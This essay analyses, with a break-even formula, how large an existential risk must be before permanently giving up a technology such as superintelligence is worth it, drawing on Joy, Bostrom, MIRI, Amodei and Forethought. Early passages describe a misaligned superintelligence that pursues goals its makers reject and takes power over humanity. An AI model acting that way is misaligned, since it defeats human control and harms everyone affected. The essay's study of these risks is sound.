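# How Large Must a Catastrophe Risk Be Before a Technology Is Worth Giving Up Forever?

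## What it means to give up a technology forever

Permanent relinquishment means deciding never to build a technology and keeping to that decision. Most bans deal with harms from which a society could recover, but a few possible technologies might transform or ruin the prospects of every later generation. The leading example is superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It could cure diseases, help prevent wars and carry a civilization from Earth to other stars if it worked as its builders hoped, but it could kill everyone if it went wrong.

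To decide whether to give up a dangerous technology forever, a civilization has to weigh the chance of ruin against what it would lose by never building it. Giving it up has dangers too, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), because war, disease and other risky inventions would remain.

"Ruin" here means an existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. People could survive the second kind. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, gives the example of a superintelligent AI that takes power and creates a future of almost no value, yet preserves humans much as people have preserved giant pandas. A worldwide totalitarian regime that never fell would also count.

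The AI in that example is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. A modern AI system's behavior comes from billions or trillions of numerical weights set by an automated training process, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that nobody can adjust those weights by hand to install a chosen goal, or say with certainty how a system will act in situations unlike its training. They report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These numbers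 are judgments, and there are no earlier superintelligences to check them against.

### The history of the idea

The idea of giving up a dangerous technology is older than the worry about AI. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, building on a proposal that states hand over nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The UN never adopted the plan. By contrast, the United States unilaterally stopped developing biological weapons, and an international convention banned them in 1972.

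Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took these cases as his models when he argued for "relinquishment" in the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, but he thought the newer technologies would require little more than knowledge, which would put them within reach of small groups. Unlike a bomb, their products might also copy themselves and multiply beyond anyone's control.

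Joy's most vivid example was nanotechnology. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything cheaply. He also warned that artificial "bacteria" able to outcompete real ones could reduce the biosphere to dust within days, a scenario that became known as gray goo. He proposed a defensive shield that would act as a kind of immune system for the planet. Joy rejected this idea because the shield might attack the biosphere, and he expected defenses against engineered organisms and robots to be about as dangerous as the threats themselves. He also considered escape into space, but doubted that it would be fair to those left behind or that the danger would stay on Earth. That left relinquishment, which he defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge."

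Joy recognized that a ban would be hard to verify. Inspectors can measure the radioactivity that nuclear tests release, but companies would pursue the new technologies commercially, and inspectors would struggle to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published on the website Extropy.org within weeks of his essay, dismissed his thoughts on relinquishment as unrealistic and accused him of slighting people who had already considered the issues deeply. That criticism bears on whether a ban could hold, but neither it nor Joy's essay settled whether a ban that held would be worth the benefits lost. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30 percent risk of human extinction and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's belief in "a better than even chance of making it through", and concluded that accepting such odds went against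 common sense. He did not work out how high the risk had to be to justify giving up a technology.

Also in 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues now work. They originally aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky soon decided that this assumption was wrong, and by 2023 MIRI was campaigning for a worldwide halt. That March, an open letter asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky declined to sign, explaining in his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* that the letter asked for too little.

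### Bans and pauses

A pause ends on a set date or when some condition is met, whereas a permanent ban has no end. Current proposals for AI range in length from weeks to unlimited, and almost all are pauses.

The shortest pause comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for capabilities research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a longer stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great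 and that safe development is possible.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls for a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above a fixed amount of computation and restrict research leading toward superintelligence. The agreement would last until development could proceed safely, which might take decades.

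Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares come closest to "never", though they do not appear to want a prohibition that lasts forever. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. The book's website carries *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, under which the prohibition would be "of unlimited duration". Bostrom observes that they seem to favor building superintelligence after a very long delay, with genetically engineered geniuses to guide the transition. Their institute, MIRI (2024), likewise holds that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic" and that humanity should build them once it knows how to do so safely.

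Few people want a permanent ban, but a ban meant to be temporary can become permanent. MIRI concedes that regulators may find it hard to tell when the danger has passed. The draft treaty leaves out any shared plan for resuming development, on the grounds that agreeing on one would be an extra difficult step. A majority of the treaty's executive council could change technical limits, but changing the treaty's basic purposes would require every member state's acceptance. A single government could therefore keep the ban in force after all the others had concluded that development was safe. A state that withdrew would have to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and would still face sabotage or military strikes if it resumed dangerous work.

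The same document also contains evidence that a superintelligence ban might collapse long before it became permanent, because treaties of unlimited duration do end. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to one on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia later abandoned it too. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests guarding against unwanted permanence in treaties generally by requiring explicit reauthorization. For a superintelligence ban, that would create a regular opportunity to lift the ban, including at times when lifting it would be a mistake.

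Estimating how much risk would justify a permanent ban also helps to judge a pause. A pause keeps the option of building later, so if later decision-makers would use that option well, a pause is worth at least as much as a permanent ban. Any risk high enough to justify the ban would then justify a pause too. A pause can also make sense at a much lower risk, because it gives up much less of the technology's benefit.

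Amodei objects to picturing AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology. He is right, but some risk will remain after the builders have done what they can. They need a threshold to judge how far their precautions must reduce the risk and whether what remains is small enough.

### Expected value, hazard and discounting

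Uncertain options are usually compared by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose an epidemic will kill 200 of a town's 1,000 people. A vaccine would protect everyone, but there is a 10 percent chance that a fault in the batch will kill the whole town. Without the vaccine, 800 people survive. With it, the expected number of survivors is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900, so the vaccine has the higher expected value. If the chance of a fault were 30 percent, the expected number would fall to 700 and the town would do better to refuse the vaccine. The two options are equal at 20 percent, which is this town's break-even probability.

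Some people would refuse the vaccine even at 10 percent, because they consider losing the whole town more than five times as bad as losing 200 people. Simple expected value, counted in survivors, gives no extra weight to the worst case. Whether a civilization should give it extra weight is a separate dispute about attitudes to risk.

The hazard rate, written λ, is the chance per unit of time that something destroys a civilization that has survived so far. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, a civilization lasts about 1,000 years on average; at 0.001 percent, it lasts about 100,000. The rate matters for a restrained civilization, one that has permanently given up the technology in question, because such a civilization still faces other dangers every year.

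The discount rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which a model reduces the weight of future welfare. At 1 percent a year, a benefit a century from now counts about 37 percent as much as the same benefit today, and a benefit a thousand years from now counts about one twenty-thousandth as much. A model with even a modest discount rate therefore gives almost no weight to the distant future, where most of the possible gains and losses from superintelligence lie.

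### The size of the stakes

The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could eventually reach. It is limited because the expansion of the universe carries the most distant galaxies away too fast for any ship to catch them. Ships travelling at close to the speed of light could reach roughly 10^22 star systems, and slower ships would reach far fewer.

Philosophers speak of "astronomical stakes" when the use of these resources depends on a decision made now. The first atomic test gives a sense of the scale. Joy recounts that physicists preparing for it in 1945 feared that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and that a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. Edward Teller said he later ruled it out entirely. About 2.3 billion people were alive, so the expected loss at that level of risk was roughly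 7,000 lives. If humanity would otherwise have settled every reachable star system, with only a million people in each, the population at any one time would be 10^28. A three-in-a-million chance of losing it would then be an expected loss of 3 × 10^22 lives, more than ten trillion times the number of people alive in 1945.

This arithmetic makes even a tiny added risk of ruin look intolerable, but it makes giving up a technology forever look just as bad if a civilization that did so would never reach other stars. It also assumes that value grows in proportion to the number of people living good lives, which many philosophers deny.

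The possible harm is as large as the possible benefit. Extinction would leave the reachable star systems without anyone from Earth, and any that stayed empty would contain no suffering. A misaligned AI or a cruel regime that spread through the same 10^22 systems could fill them with suffering. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a dictator who rules the world forever and could create anything from the best possible society to the worst, depending on what the dictator wanted. Toward the worst end of that range, the future would have negative value, and extinction would have been the smaller loss.

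## The break-even formula

Suppose a technology has a 20 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and a civilization must either build it or relinquish it permanently. The choice depends on the value of the future in three cases: V_S if the technology succeeds, V_M if it ends in catastrophe, and V_R if the civilization relinquishes it.

Let p be the probability of catastrophe. Building leads to V_S with probability 1 − p and to V_M with probability p, so its expected value is (1 − p) × V_S + p × V_M. Relinquishing leads to V_R. At the break-even probability, p*, the two options are equally good:

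(1 − p*) × V_S + p* × V_M = V_R

The left side equals V_S − p* × (V_S − V_M), so rearranging gives

p* = (V_S − V_R) / (V_S − V_M)

The numerator is the value lost by relinquishing a technology that would have succeeded. The denominator is the difference in value between success and catastrophe. Building is better than relinquishing only when the risk is below p*. For the town deciding on a vaccine, V_S was 1,000 survivors, V_R was 800 and V_M was zero, so the formula gives 200/1,000, or 20 percent.

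Nobody has a unit for the value of a whole future, but the formula needs only ratios. Dividing the top and bottom by V_S gives

p* = (1 − a) / (1 − b)

Here a is the retained share, V_R/V_S, the fraction of a successful future's value that a restrained civilization keeps. The catastrophe ratio, b, is V_M/V_S, which is zero if the catastrophe leaves nothing of value and negative if it leaves something worse than nothing.

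Doctors face a similar choice when deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic solution, which is to treat if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Relinquishment resembles a treatment for a catastrophe that might never have happened, so B is V_R − V_M, H is V_S − V_R, and the doctor's threshold is the same as p*. If relinquishing would gain four times as much value in the bad case as it would lose in the good case, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. In economics, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) derives the same kind of cutoff for AI, with the value of death set at zero.

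### What goes into each value

Each of the three values is an average over many possible futures. The Effective Altruism Forum poll *quick polls on agi doom* asked readers how much risk would make it unacceptable to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and listed considerations that affect each value. V_S depends partly on how good life would be after a successful AGI. V_R depends partly on whether humanity would settle the universe without AGI and how large the other existential risks are each year. V_M depends partly on how much value a rogue AGI would create if it settled the universe.

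Because V_S is an average, it may be far below the value of the best possible future. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that futures without a catastrophe could differ enormously in value, for example because groups with different moral views might divide up space and only some would use their part well. If successful futures reach a tenth of the best possible value on average, a restrained civilization that reaches only a twentieth of it still has a retained share of 0.5.

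Rare outcomes can dominate V_M in the same way. If nine catastrophes in ten leave a future with no value, and one in ten leaves a future ten times as bad as success would be good, then b is −1.

The calculation must also use the same definition of catastrophe throughout. Suppose a technology has an 80 percent chance of a good future worth 1, a 10 percent chance of human extinction, and a 10 percent chance that a misaligned AI keeps humans alive in a future worth nothing. A restrained civilization would be worth 0.85. Counting both bad outcomes as catastrophes makes the risk 20 percent and p* 15 percent, so the civilization should relinquish the technology. Counting only extinction lowers the risk to 10 percent, but it also lowers the average value of the remaining futures to 0.89 and p* to about 4 percent, so the civilization should still relinquish. Comparing the 10 percent risk of extinction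 with the 15 percent threshold would wrongly favor building. This is an easy mistake to make because estimates of AI risk often refer to extinction alone. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a related error in medicine, in which the same bad outcome affects both the probability of a disease and the value of having it.

### Break-even probabilities for different futures

The table gives p* for three retained shares and four values of the catastrophe ratio b. If b is 0.1, the future after a catastrophe is a tenth as good as success. If b is −1, it is as bad as success is good, and if b is −9, it is nine times as bad as that.

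| Retained share | b = 0.1 | b = 0 | b = −1 | b = −9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a near 0 | 111% | about 100% | 50% | 10% |
| a = 0.5 | 56% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| a = 0.9 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |

If the risk is 20 percent, building is better wherever the break-even risk in the table is above 20 percent. A civilization that would keep 90 percent of the value without the technology should give it up in all four columns. One that would keep half or less should build it, unless catastrophe is much worse than nothing. In the bottom row of the b = −9 column, even a 2 percent risk is too high.

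The formula gives a break-even probability above 100 percent, like the 111 percent in the top row, whenever b is larger than a. In these cases even the catastrophe is better than the restrained future, so building is the better choice at any level of risk, including certain catastrophe.

The "standard gamble", which health researchers use to measure how bad an illness is, gives a similar result. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* describes a choice between living with a condition and taking a gamble that either restores perfect health or kills immediately. The value of living with the condition is the chance of success at which people find the two options equally good. Someone who would accept at most a 10 percent risk of death values it at 0.9. This value corresponds to the retained share when b is zero, because then a = 1 − p*. In the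 version in *Developing a Valuation Function for the Preference-Based Multiple Sclerosis Index*, patients can accept a treatment with no chance of success, which marks the condition as worse than death.

A p* above 100 percent might come from the view that a misaligned AI would fill the galaxies with something of modest value while a restrained civilization stayed small. People who think such an AI's projects would be worth nothing will set b to zero, which makes p* at most 100 percent. If a is above 1, p* is negative, because the restrained future is better than the successful one. The civilization should then refuse the technology even if it is perfectly safe.

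### Earth against the cosmos

The simplest estimate of p* for superintelligence assumes that a restrained civilization never leaves Earth, that value is proportional to the resources a civilization uses, and that a catastrophe leaves a future worth zero. Measured in star systems, the restrained civilization has one and the successful civilization has 10^22. The retained share is therefore 10^−22, and

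p* = (1 − 10^−22) / (1 − 0) = 1 − 10^−22

As a percentage, the break-even risk is 99.99… with twenty nines after the decimal point. Building would have the higher expected value unless success were less likely than correctly calling about 73 coin tosses in a row. With a 20 percent risk, building the technology has an expected value of 8 × 10^21 star systems, compared with one star system for relinquishing it. At a 99.9 percent risk, the expected value of building would still be 10^19 star systems.

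Better astronomical estimates do not change the result much. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that the 20 billion or so reachable galaxies contain between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Ships limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only about a thousandth as much matter, which would raise the retained share to roughly 10^−19. Comparing power instead of stars lowers the share to 5 × 10^−30, since Earth intercepts about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and Ord puts the power available across all the reachable galaxies at 4 × 10^46 watts. p* would fall to 99 percent only if the original estimate of the retained share, 10^−22, were too small by a factor of 10^20.

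The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. The formula also leads to the same recommendation for almost any dangerous technology needed to settle space, however reckless its builders are.

### What can lower the threshold

p* can fall from nearly 100 percent only through a large retained share (a), a negative catastrophe ratio (b), or a different way of handling value, time or risk. The formula contains only a and b, so the third option lies outside it. Raising a shrinks the numerator, and lowering b below zero enlarges the denominator. A positive b raises p*.

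For the technology with a 20 percent risk, relinquishing is better when b is zero only if a is above 0.8, meaning that a restrained civilization keeps more than four-fifths of the value of a successful one. If a is close to zero, b must be below about −4, meaning that the average catastrophe is more than about four times as bad as success is good. Less extreme values can also lower the break-even probability to 20 percent, such as a = 0.5 and b = −1.5.

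Arguments by analogy often depend on an unstated value of a. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car, including the passenger's two closest relatives. Any sane passenger would refuse, and the formula gives the same answer. If each passenger has 40 years to live, refusing loses about one four-millionth of that time, so a is very close to 1 and p* is about one in four million. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease who will otherwise die within months. That patient loses a great deal by refusing, so a is low and a high risk is worth taking. Neither analogy can settle whether superintelligence is worth the risk without an argument about how much a restrained civilization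 would lose.

The relationship between value and resources affects the threshold through a. If goodness has a ceiling, and a civilization on Earth could come close to it, then 10^22 star systems might add very little. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, living on Earth or beyond it, without war or unnecessary suffering. It argues that, by common-sense intuition, no future could be good enough to justify giving up a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1 percent chance of that future and a 99.9 percent risk of painless extinction.

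In the formula, that intuition means the utopia's retained share is at least 0.001, more than a billion billion times the naive estimate. But this implies only that p* is at most 99.9 percent. Someone could share the intuition and still build a technology with a 20 percent risk, because refusing it requires a retained share above 0.8. The intuition may also reflect a dislike of gambling with everything, rather than a belief that larger futures add little value. And a restrained civilization may never become a utopia, so V_R must include the futures in which it does much worse.

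If there is a limit to how good the future can be but not to how bad it can be, a tiny chance of a terrible future can outweigh the good ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* calculates that if the common-sense utopia is close to the best possible future, a cosmos devoted to producing suffering could be more than 10^22 times as bad as the utopia is good. The expected value of human survival would then be negative if the chance of such a cosmos were more than about one in 10^22. If V_S is negative, a and b no longer have their usual meaning, because dividing by a negative number reverses every comparison. The civilization can still use the original formula, with V_S, V_R and V_M, as long as success is better than catastrophe.

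Discounting also affects a, because it shrinks the value of distant galaxies much more than the value of life on Earth in the next century. Risk aversion, by contrast, replaces the expected value in the first step of the derivation.

### A ban that may fail

So far, relinquishing has led to V_R with certainty, but a civilization can only try to relinquish a technology. Let q be the probability that a ban holds forever, and let r be the probability of catastrophe if the ban fails and someone builds the technology anyway. The ban's expected value is

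q × V_R + (1 − q) × [(1 − r) × V_S + r × V_M]

By definition, V_R is worth the same as building the technology at a risk of p*. The ban therefore amounts to a chance q of building at risk p* and a chance 1 − q of building at risk r. Expected value falls in a straight line as risk rises, so the ban is worth exactly as much as building at the average of those two risks. It beats building now when

p > q × p* + (1 − q) × r

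If the technology would arrive with the same risk after a failed ban, r equals p and the condition reduces to p > p*, the same break-even point as for a ban that is certain to hold. The ban's advantage or disadvantage is multiplied by q, so a ban with a 10 percent chance of holding has a tenth of the expected effect of a certain one. It is still a good idea in exactly the same cases, leaving aside any downside of the attempt itself.

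The break-even point moves when r differs from p. Suppose the technology has a 20 percent risk if built now, a is 0.9 and b is zero, so that p* is 10 percent, and a ban has an even chance of holding. If the risk would still be 20 percent after the ban failed, the ban is equivalent to building at a 15 percent risk, which is better than building now. If the risk would fall to 10 percent, the ban is equivalent to building at 10 percent, and its advantage over building now doubles. If more reckless developers would raise the risk to 40 percent, the ban is equivalent to building at 25 percent, and building now is better. The ban loses its advantage once r passes 30 percent.

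Recklessness after a ban fails matters much more when the ban was unlikely to hold. If failure raises the risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 22 percent, a ban with a 10 percent chance of holding is worse than building the technology, while a ban with a 90 percent chance of holding is better than building it even if failure makes catastrophe certain.

Bostrom lists several ways a pause on AI could make its eventual arrival more dangerous. Work might move underground or to less scrupulous developers, or governments might exempt military projects. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls a voluntary moratorium "more an aspiration than a viable plan", because rival states would not wait for one another. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium would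 be in a state's own interest under certain conditions, but sees little prospect of one at present. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that some countries might be reckless enough to build superintelligence anyway, and concludes that a treaty needs monitoring and strict enforcement. Enforcement could raise q, but a country that evaded it would probably be secretive and in a hurry.

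A ban might also make the technology safer when it arrives. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that secret state facilities might undermine their proposed agreement, but they argue that a long pause would give people time to be careful. They think even five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, though it might not be enough. Both effects could occur under the same ban. For example, safety research might progress for ten years before a secret project breaks the agreement, and r would then depend on whether that project used the research.

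If a civilization that gives up the technology keeps very little of its potential value, a ban can be worth attempting only if it might not last. In the naive cosmic case, p* is almost 100 percent, so a permanent ban would lose almost everything. Suppose that a ban would cut the risk from 20 percent to 10 percent if the technology eventually arrived. The ban is then worth attempting if 0.2 > q + 0.1 × (1 − q), where q is the chance that it becomes permanent. This holds only if q is below one in nine. The delay itself would lose almost nothing. Ord calculates that the reachable universe shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year, so a century's delay would lose about one part in 50 million.

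These calculations assume that success is worth the same whoever achieves it. Amodei's argument that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first implies that it matters who succeeds. In the earlier example, the ban has an even chance of holding, a is 0.9, b is zero and the risk stays at 20 percent. If success after a failed ban were worth only half as much because a dictatorship would control the technology, the ban's expected value would fall from 0.85 to 0.65 of V_S. Building now, which is worth 0.8, would then be the better choice.

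## The maxipok rule and permanent bans

The break-even formula needs an estimate of how good each future would be, which nobody can make with much confidence. Bostrom's maxipok rule avoids most of that work by comparing only probabilities. Under maxipok, anyone acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule supports long delays, but it is harder to predict whether it supports a permanent ban, because the ban can itself be an existential catastrophe.

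### The price of delay

Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) starts with an estimate of about 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. If each star could support 10 billion people, each second of delay in settling them would mean losing more than 10^13 potential lives. If computers ran simulated minds instead, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second. A total utilitarian, who ranks futures by the sum of everyone's welfare, would therefore seem to have nothing more urgent to do than speed up technology.

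Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because the loss from delay is a tiny share of the total. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. The figure is sound, since a settled region that yielded value evenly for a billion years would lose 1 percent of that value by starting 10 million years late, and a longer-lived region would justify a longer wait. He concludes that total utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

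Ord estimates that the reachable universe shrinks by one part in 5 billion a year, which implies an even smaller loss from delay. Light leaving Earth now could eventually reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light years away, and that radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the yearly loss is 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or about three galaxies. Losing 1 percent would take around 50 million years, five times as long as the delay in Bostrom's example. Stars also burn fuel during the delay, but Ord notes that they radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light, so this waste would hardly matter to a civilization that could extract energy from matter in other ways.

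The table applies his estimates to a technology with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe today. It assumes that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value and that the value of success is proportional to the number of galaxies it opens up. The last column gives the risk at which building after the delay is as good as building now.

| Delay | Reachable galaxies lost | Break-even risk after the delay |
|---|---|---|
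| 1 million years | 0.02% | 19.98% |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 19.8% |
| 100 million years | 2% | 18.4% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 0% |
| 10 billion years | 80% | none low enough |

A delay of one century would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 20 percent to 19.9999984 percent. This threshold is based on the galaxies lost by waiting, and it would change if the standard cosmological model, in which a constant dark energy drives the expansion of space, were wrong. It also leaves out the other dangers a civilization faces while it waits. If those amounted to one chance in a million each year, the expected loss from them would be about 5,000 times the loss from the galaxies.

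Bostrom's argument works because delay loses only a small fraction of the future, but a permanent ban on a technology needed to leave Earth would lose almost all of it. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, the cluster around the Milky Way, would still be within reach, and a civilization confined to Earth would not get even those. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now mostly use his phrase for the loss from failed or flawed expansion, which is the kind of waste this ban would cause.

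### When a ban is the catastrophe

Bostrom equates the safety of technological development with "the probability that colonization will eventually occur". By that standard, a peaceful civilization that stayed on Earth forever would have no safety at all. His 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* explicitly counts "permanent stagnation" as a kind of existential catastrophe, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Technological maturity means roughly the highest feasible productivity and control over nature.

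A civilization that follows maxipok therefore compares its chances of an OK outcome with and without the technology. If it builds the technology, its chance is 1 − p, where p is the probability of catastrophe. If it gives the technology up, its chance is s, the probability that it still reaches an acceptable future by other means. It should build if 1 − p is greater than s.

Suppose building superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. Without it, a civilization has a 70 percent chance of surviving long enough to attempt settling other stars, and then a 60 percent chance of succeeding. Its chance of success without superintelligence, s, is therefore 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. Building superintelligence gives it an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, so maxipok favors building despite the risk. If the chance were 95 percent at each step, s would be about 90 percent and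 maxipok would favor giving superintelligence up.

These results match the break-even formula when every OK outcome is worth 1 and every catastrophe is worth zero. The catastrophe ratio b is then zero and the retained share a equals s, so p* is 1 − s. That is 58 percent in the first case and about 10 percent in the second. If superintelligence were the only route to an acceptable future, s would be zero and maxipok would favor building even at a 99 percent risk.

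On a strict reading of the 2013 definition, a permanent ban on something as powerful as superintelligence seems to be a catastrophe however well people live, because a civilization that keeps the ban arguably never reaches technological maturity. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short version of *Beyond Existential Risk*, instead defines a catastrophe as something that leaves the future roughly as bad as extinction would. Under that definition, whether a ban that left Earth flourishing would be a catastrophe depends on how much the unsettled galaxies were worth.

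*Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to using one term for both extinction and stagnation. It argues that preventing extinction would be a priority on most ethical views, whereas the importance of preventing stagnation is a separate question. Someone who cared only about survival would ban a technology whenever civilization was more likely to survive without it, even if the survivors never left Earth. Much of the disagreement about whether "reducing existential risk" supports a ban is about whether the term should include stagnation.

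### Existential impact and trajectory impact

Maxipok also ignores differences among acceptable futures. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi build their case against the rule on those differences. They compare an action with a baseline in which people waste the time or money they could have used. Let P_x be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if people take the action, and K_x the expected value of the future if they avoid it. P_0 and K_0 are the same quantities for the baseline. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the action's overall impact is P_x × K_x − P_0 × K_0. Adding and subtracting P_x × K_0 splits this into two parts:

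overall impact = (P_x − P_0) × K_0 + P_x × (K_x − K_0)

The part containing P_x − P_0 is the existential impact, the gain from making a catastrophe less likely. The part containing K_x − K_0 is the trajectory impact, the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe happens.

An action's existential impact and trajectory impact can have opposite signs. In a case called Strong World Government, advanced bioweapons give small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth. A world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would lower the value of civilization by 5 percent at all future times. If K_0 is 1, the existential impact is 0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, for an overall impact of −0.04. Governments that followed maxipok would unite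 anyway, and the expected value of the future would be 0.95 instead of 0.99.

The break-even formula gives the same result. A future under the world government retains 95 percent of the value of a future that escapes bioterrorism without one, so p* is 5 percent. A 1 percent risk is therefore not enough to justify the government, but a 6 percent risk would be. The 5 percent loss is invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real loss, so the case shows only that maxipok can give the wrong answer.

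Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, so one counterexample cannot refute it. MacAskill and Assadi therefore test the more precise claim that, in the decisions with the highest long-term stakes, any action that is near-best in overall impact is also close to near-best in existential impact. For example, an action that achieves 90 percent of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88 percent of the greatest possible existential impact. If this claim is right, people looking for the most valuable thing to do lose little by considering existential risk alone.

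### Do futures fall into two clusters?

The precise claim holds if possible futures form two clusters, one with a value near zero and one with a very high value, and no action can lead to a future outside them. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. If every future without a catastrophe were worth between 0.999 and 1, no reform could have a trajectory impact above 0.001, while removing a 1 percent risk of extinction would be worth about ten times that. The Strong World Government case could not arise, because no future would be worth 0.95.

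Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best path over time. A civilization good enough to achieve 1 percent of the possible value might then go on to achieve 90 percent. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. In an economic version of Bostrom's suggestion, very rich people run out of selfish things to buy and spend the rest of their wealth on doing good. But some selfish desires, such as the desire to live as long as possible, have no natural limit, and people with moral goals might have the wrong ones, as in the essay's example of a civilization that spends its resources on endless temples to a favored god.

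Another defense of the two clusters is that the best use of matter and energy may be thousands of times better than almost any other likely use, so any future that missed it would be close to worthless. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but they argue that it would not establish that futures fall into two clusters, because different groups might divide up space. If groups that used their resources in the best way controlled 30 percent of space, the future would have about 30 percent of its possible value, and their share could be anything from zero to 100 percent. A low upper limit on value might also produce two clusters, though that idea also has difficulties.

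The division of space is the more serious problem for Dichotomy, since it requires neither a dictator nor an unusual theory of value. A defender could answer that the differences between thousands of independent groups would average out, leaving nearly all surviving futures with a similar total value. But that answer would fail if a decision made before the groups separated affected all of them, as a permanent ban on a technology would.

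Maxipok might still be right if the effects of everything short of catastrophe faded in the long run. MacAskill and Assadi think this century is at least as likely to lock in some values, institutions or distribution of power as it is to bring extinction. AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it could copy itself and check its goals against stored versions. The first groups to settle star systems might also be able to hold them against much stronger attackers. A civilization that gave up AGI couldn't use it to enforce its rules, and might be slow to reach other stars. Its ban would last only if each generation chose to keep it, so a ban on AI would be harder to lock in than many arrangements that AI could enforce.

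### Replies in defense of the rule

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who responded to MacAskill and Assadi on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks they attack too strong a version of maxipok. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he calls it a "type error" to describe the rule as false, because any heuristic will sometimes give the wrong answer and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics. He doubts he would have accepted the precise claim they attack even when he broadly agreed with maxipok. He also objects that the essay shows that better actions may exist, but not that people who tried to find them would do better than people who followed maxipok.

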